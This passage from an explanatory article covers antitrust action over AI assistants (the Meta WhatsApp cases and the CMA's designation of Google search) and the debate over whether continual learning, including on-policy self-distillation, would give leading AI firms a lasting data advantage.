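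Italy's competition authority made a more specific argument about user data when it opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to build its assistant into WhatsApp. It warned that people could become dependent on Meta AI, partly because the assistant's answers could get more useful as it learned from what they told it. This argument combines within-user learning with access to WhatsApp's audience, which no new chatbot could reach by itself.

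In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose temporary measures.

Authorities have intervened most in search, where the United States and the European Union require Google to share data. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special status in search that lets the CMA impose rules on the company. The status covers Google's AI-written search summaries but not the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

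The cases against Meta are mainly about access to customers. They could help a rival even if user data turned out to be worth little, because a firm whose chatbot is not available on WhatsApp loses revenue as well as user data.

### The dispute over continual learning

Today's chatbots mostly stop learning when their makers release them. They can use notes and earlier messages, but their weights stay the same until the next version. Continual learning would let a model keep changing its weights as it works. Some people in the industry expect this to make the data loop decisive.

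Patel used to doubt that the firms with the most users had pulled ahead. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observed that earlier feedback loops, including those based on chat use and synthetic data, had done little to reduce competition, and that the top three firms kept changing places every month or so. He suspected that something, perhaps staff moves, rumours or reverse engineering, was cancelling out any runaway advantage.

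A reader who replied to Patel thought this had happened because the data behind recent progress was available to everyone, and wondered whether it would last once AI could do a typical researcher's job.

By August 2026, Patel had come to expect continual learning to give leading firms the protection they lack. In *8 Predictions*, he argues that the best model would attract more difficult work and more feedback, which would make it smarter. A customer who left would lose something like an employee with months of experience and have to train a new one from scratch.

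His two positions are compatible if the new kind of learning spreads to competitors less than the old kind. Anything a model learned inside one company probably would spread less.

#### Why single sessions are hard to learn from

Such learning is still difficult because, as Patel explains in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, training changes a model's weights very inefficiently. Cursor Tab can learn from live use because its huge number of requests all train it on the same task, suggesting edits that developers accept. One company's sessions contain far fewer examples of each thing a model would need to learn.

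A model can learn quickly from text in its context window, but keeping that text available takes a lot of memory. Patel puts the figure at 320 kilobytes per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so a million tokens of work for a single customer would need about 320 gigabytes.

One proposed solution is on-policy self-distillation. The firm takes a model that has a long session c in front of it and uses it to teach a copy of the same model that does not. The copy writes an answer y to a task x, and training reduces

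Σₜ D[π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), π(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

Here D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the sum covers every token in the answer. Suppose the session shows that a bank never uses a certain library. The model gives that library a 2% chance of appearing in its code when the session is in its context, and a 40% chance when it isn't. Training pushes the 40% towards 2%, so the model learns to follow the rule without the session.

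People disagree about how soon this will work well. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel wrote in 2025 that the problem would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

#### Who would benefit

Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to run. AI firms keep costs down by using one set of weights to answer many requests at the same time. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. A large company might generate that many, but one person's private copy could need over 100 times as much computing power per answer as a shared model. Smaller firms and consumers would probably have to share a model or use a cheaper kind of customisation.

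The companies best able to afford a private copy of a model are also the most worried about their data. Patel expects AI firms to offer them discounts for allowing training on that data, or to withhold the best models if they refuse. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was close to the second approach, and customers objected even though the rule did not allow training. A company might agree to training more readily if everything the model learned stayed in that company's own copy, but then the AI firm's other customers would gain nothing.

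Continual learning would also push firms to release models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it publicly in June. Patel points out that a competitor could spend that much time learning from real customers.

Flybridge, a firm that invests in start-ups, expects the main winners to be companies that own unusual data from their use of AI. It has an interest in this being true. Still, such a company could train its own copy of an open-weight model and keep the result. The model would be a few months behind the best closed ones, but no supplier could take away what it had learned.
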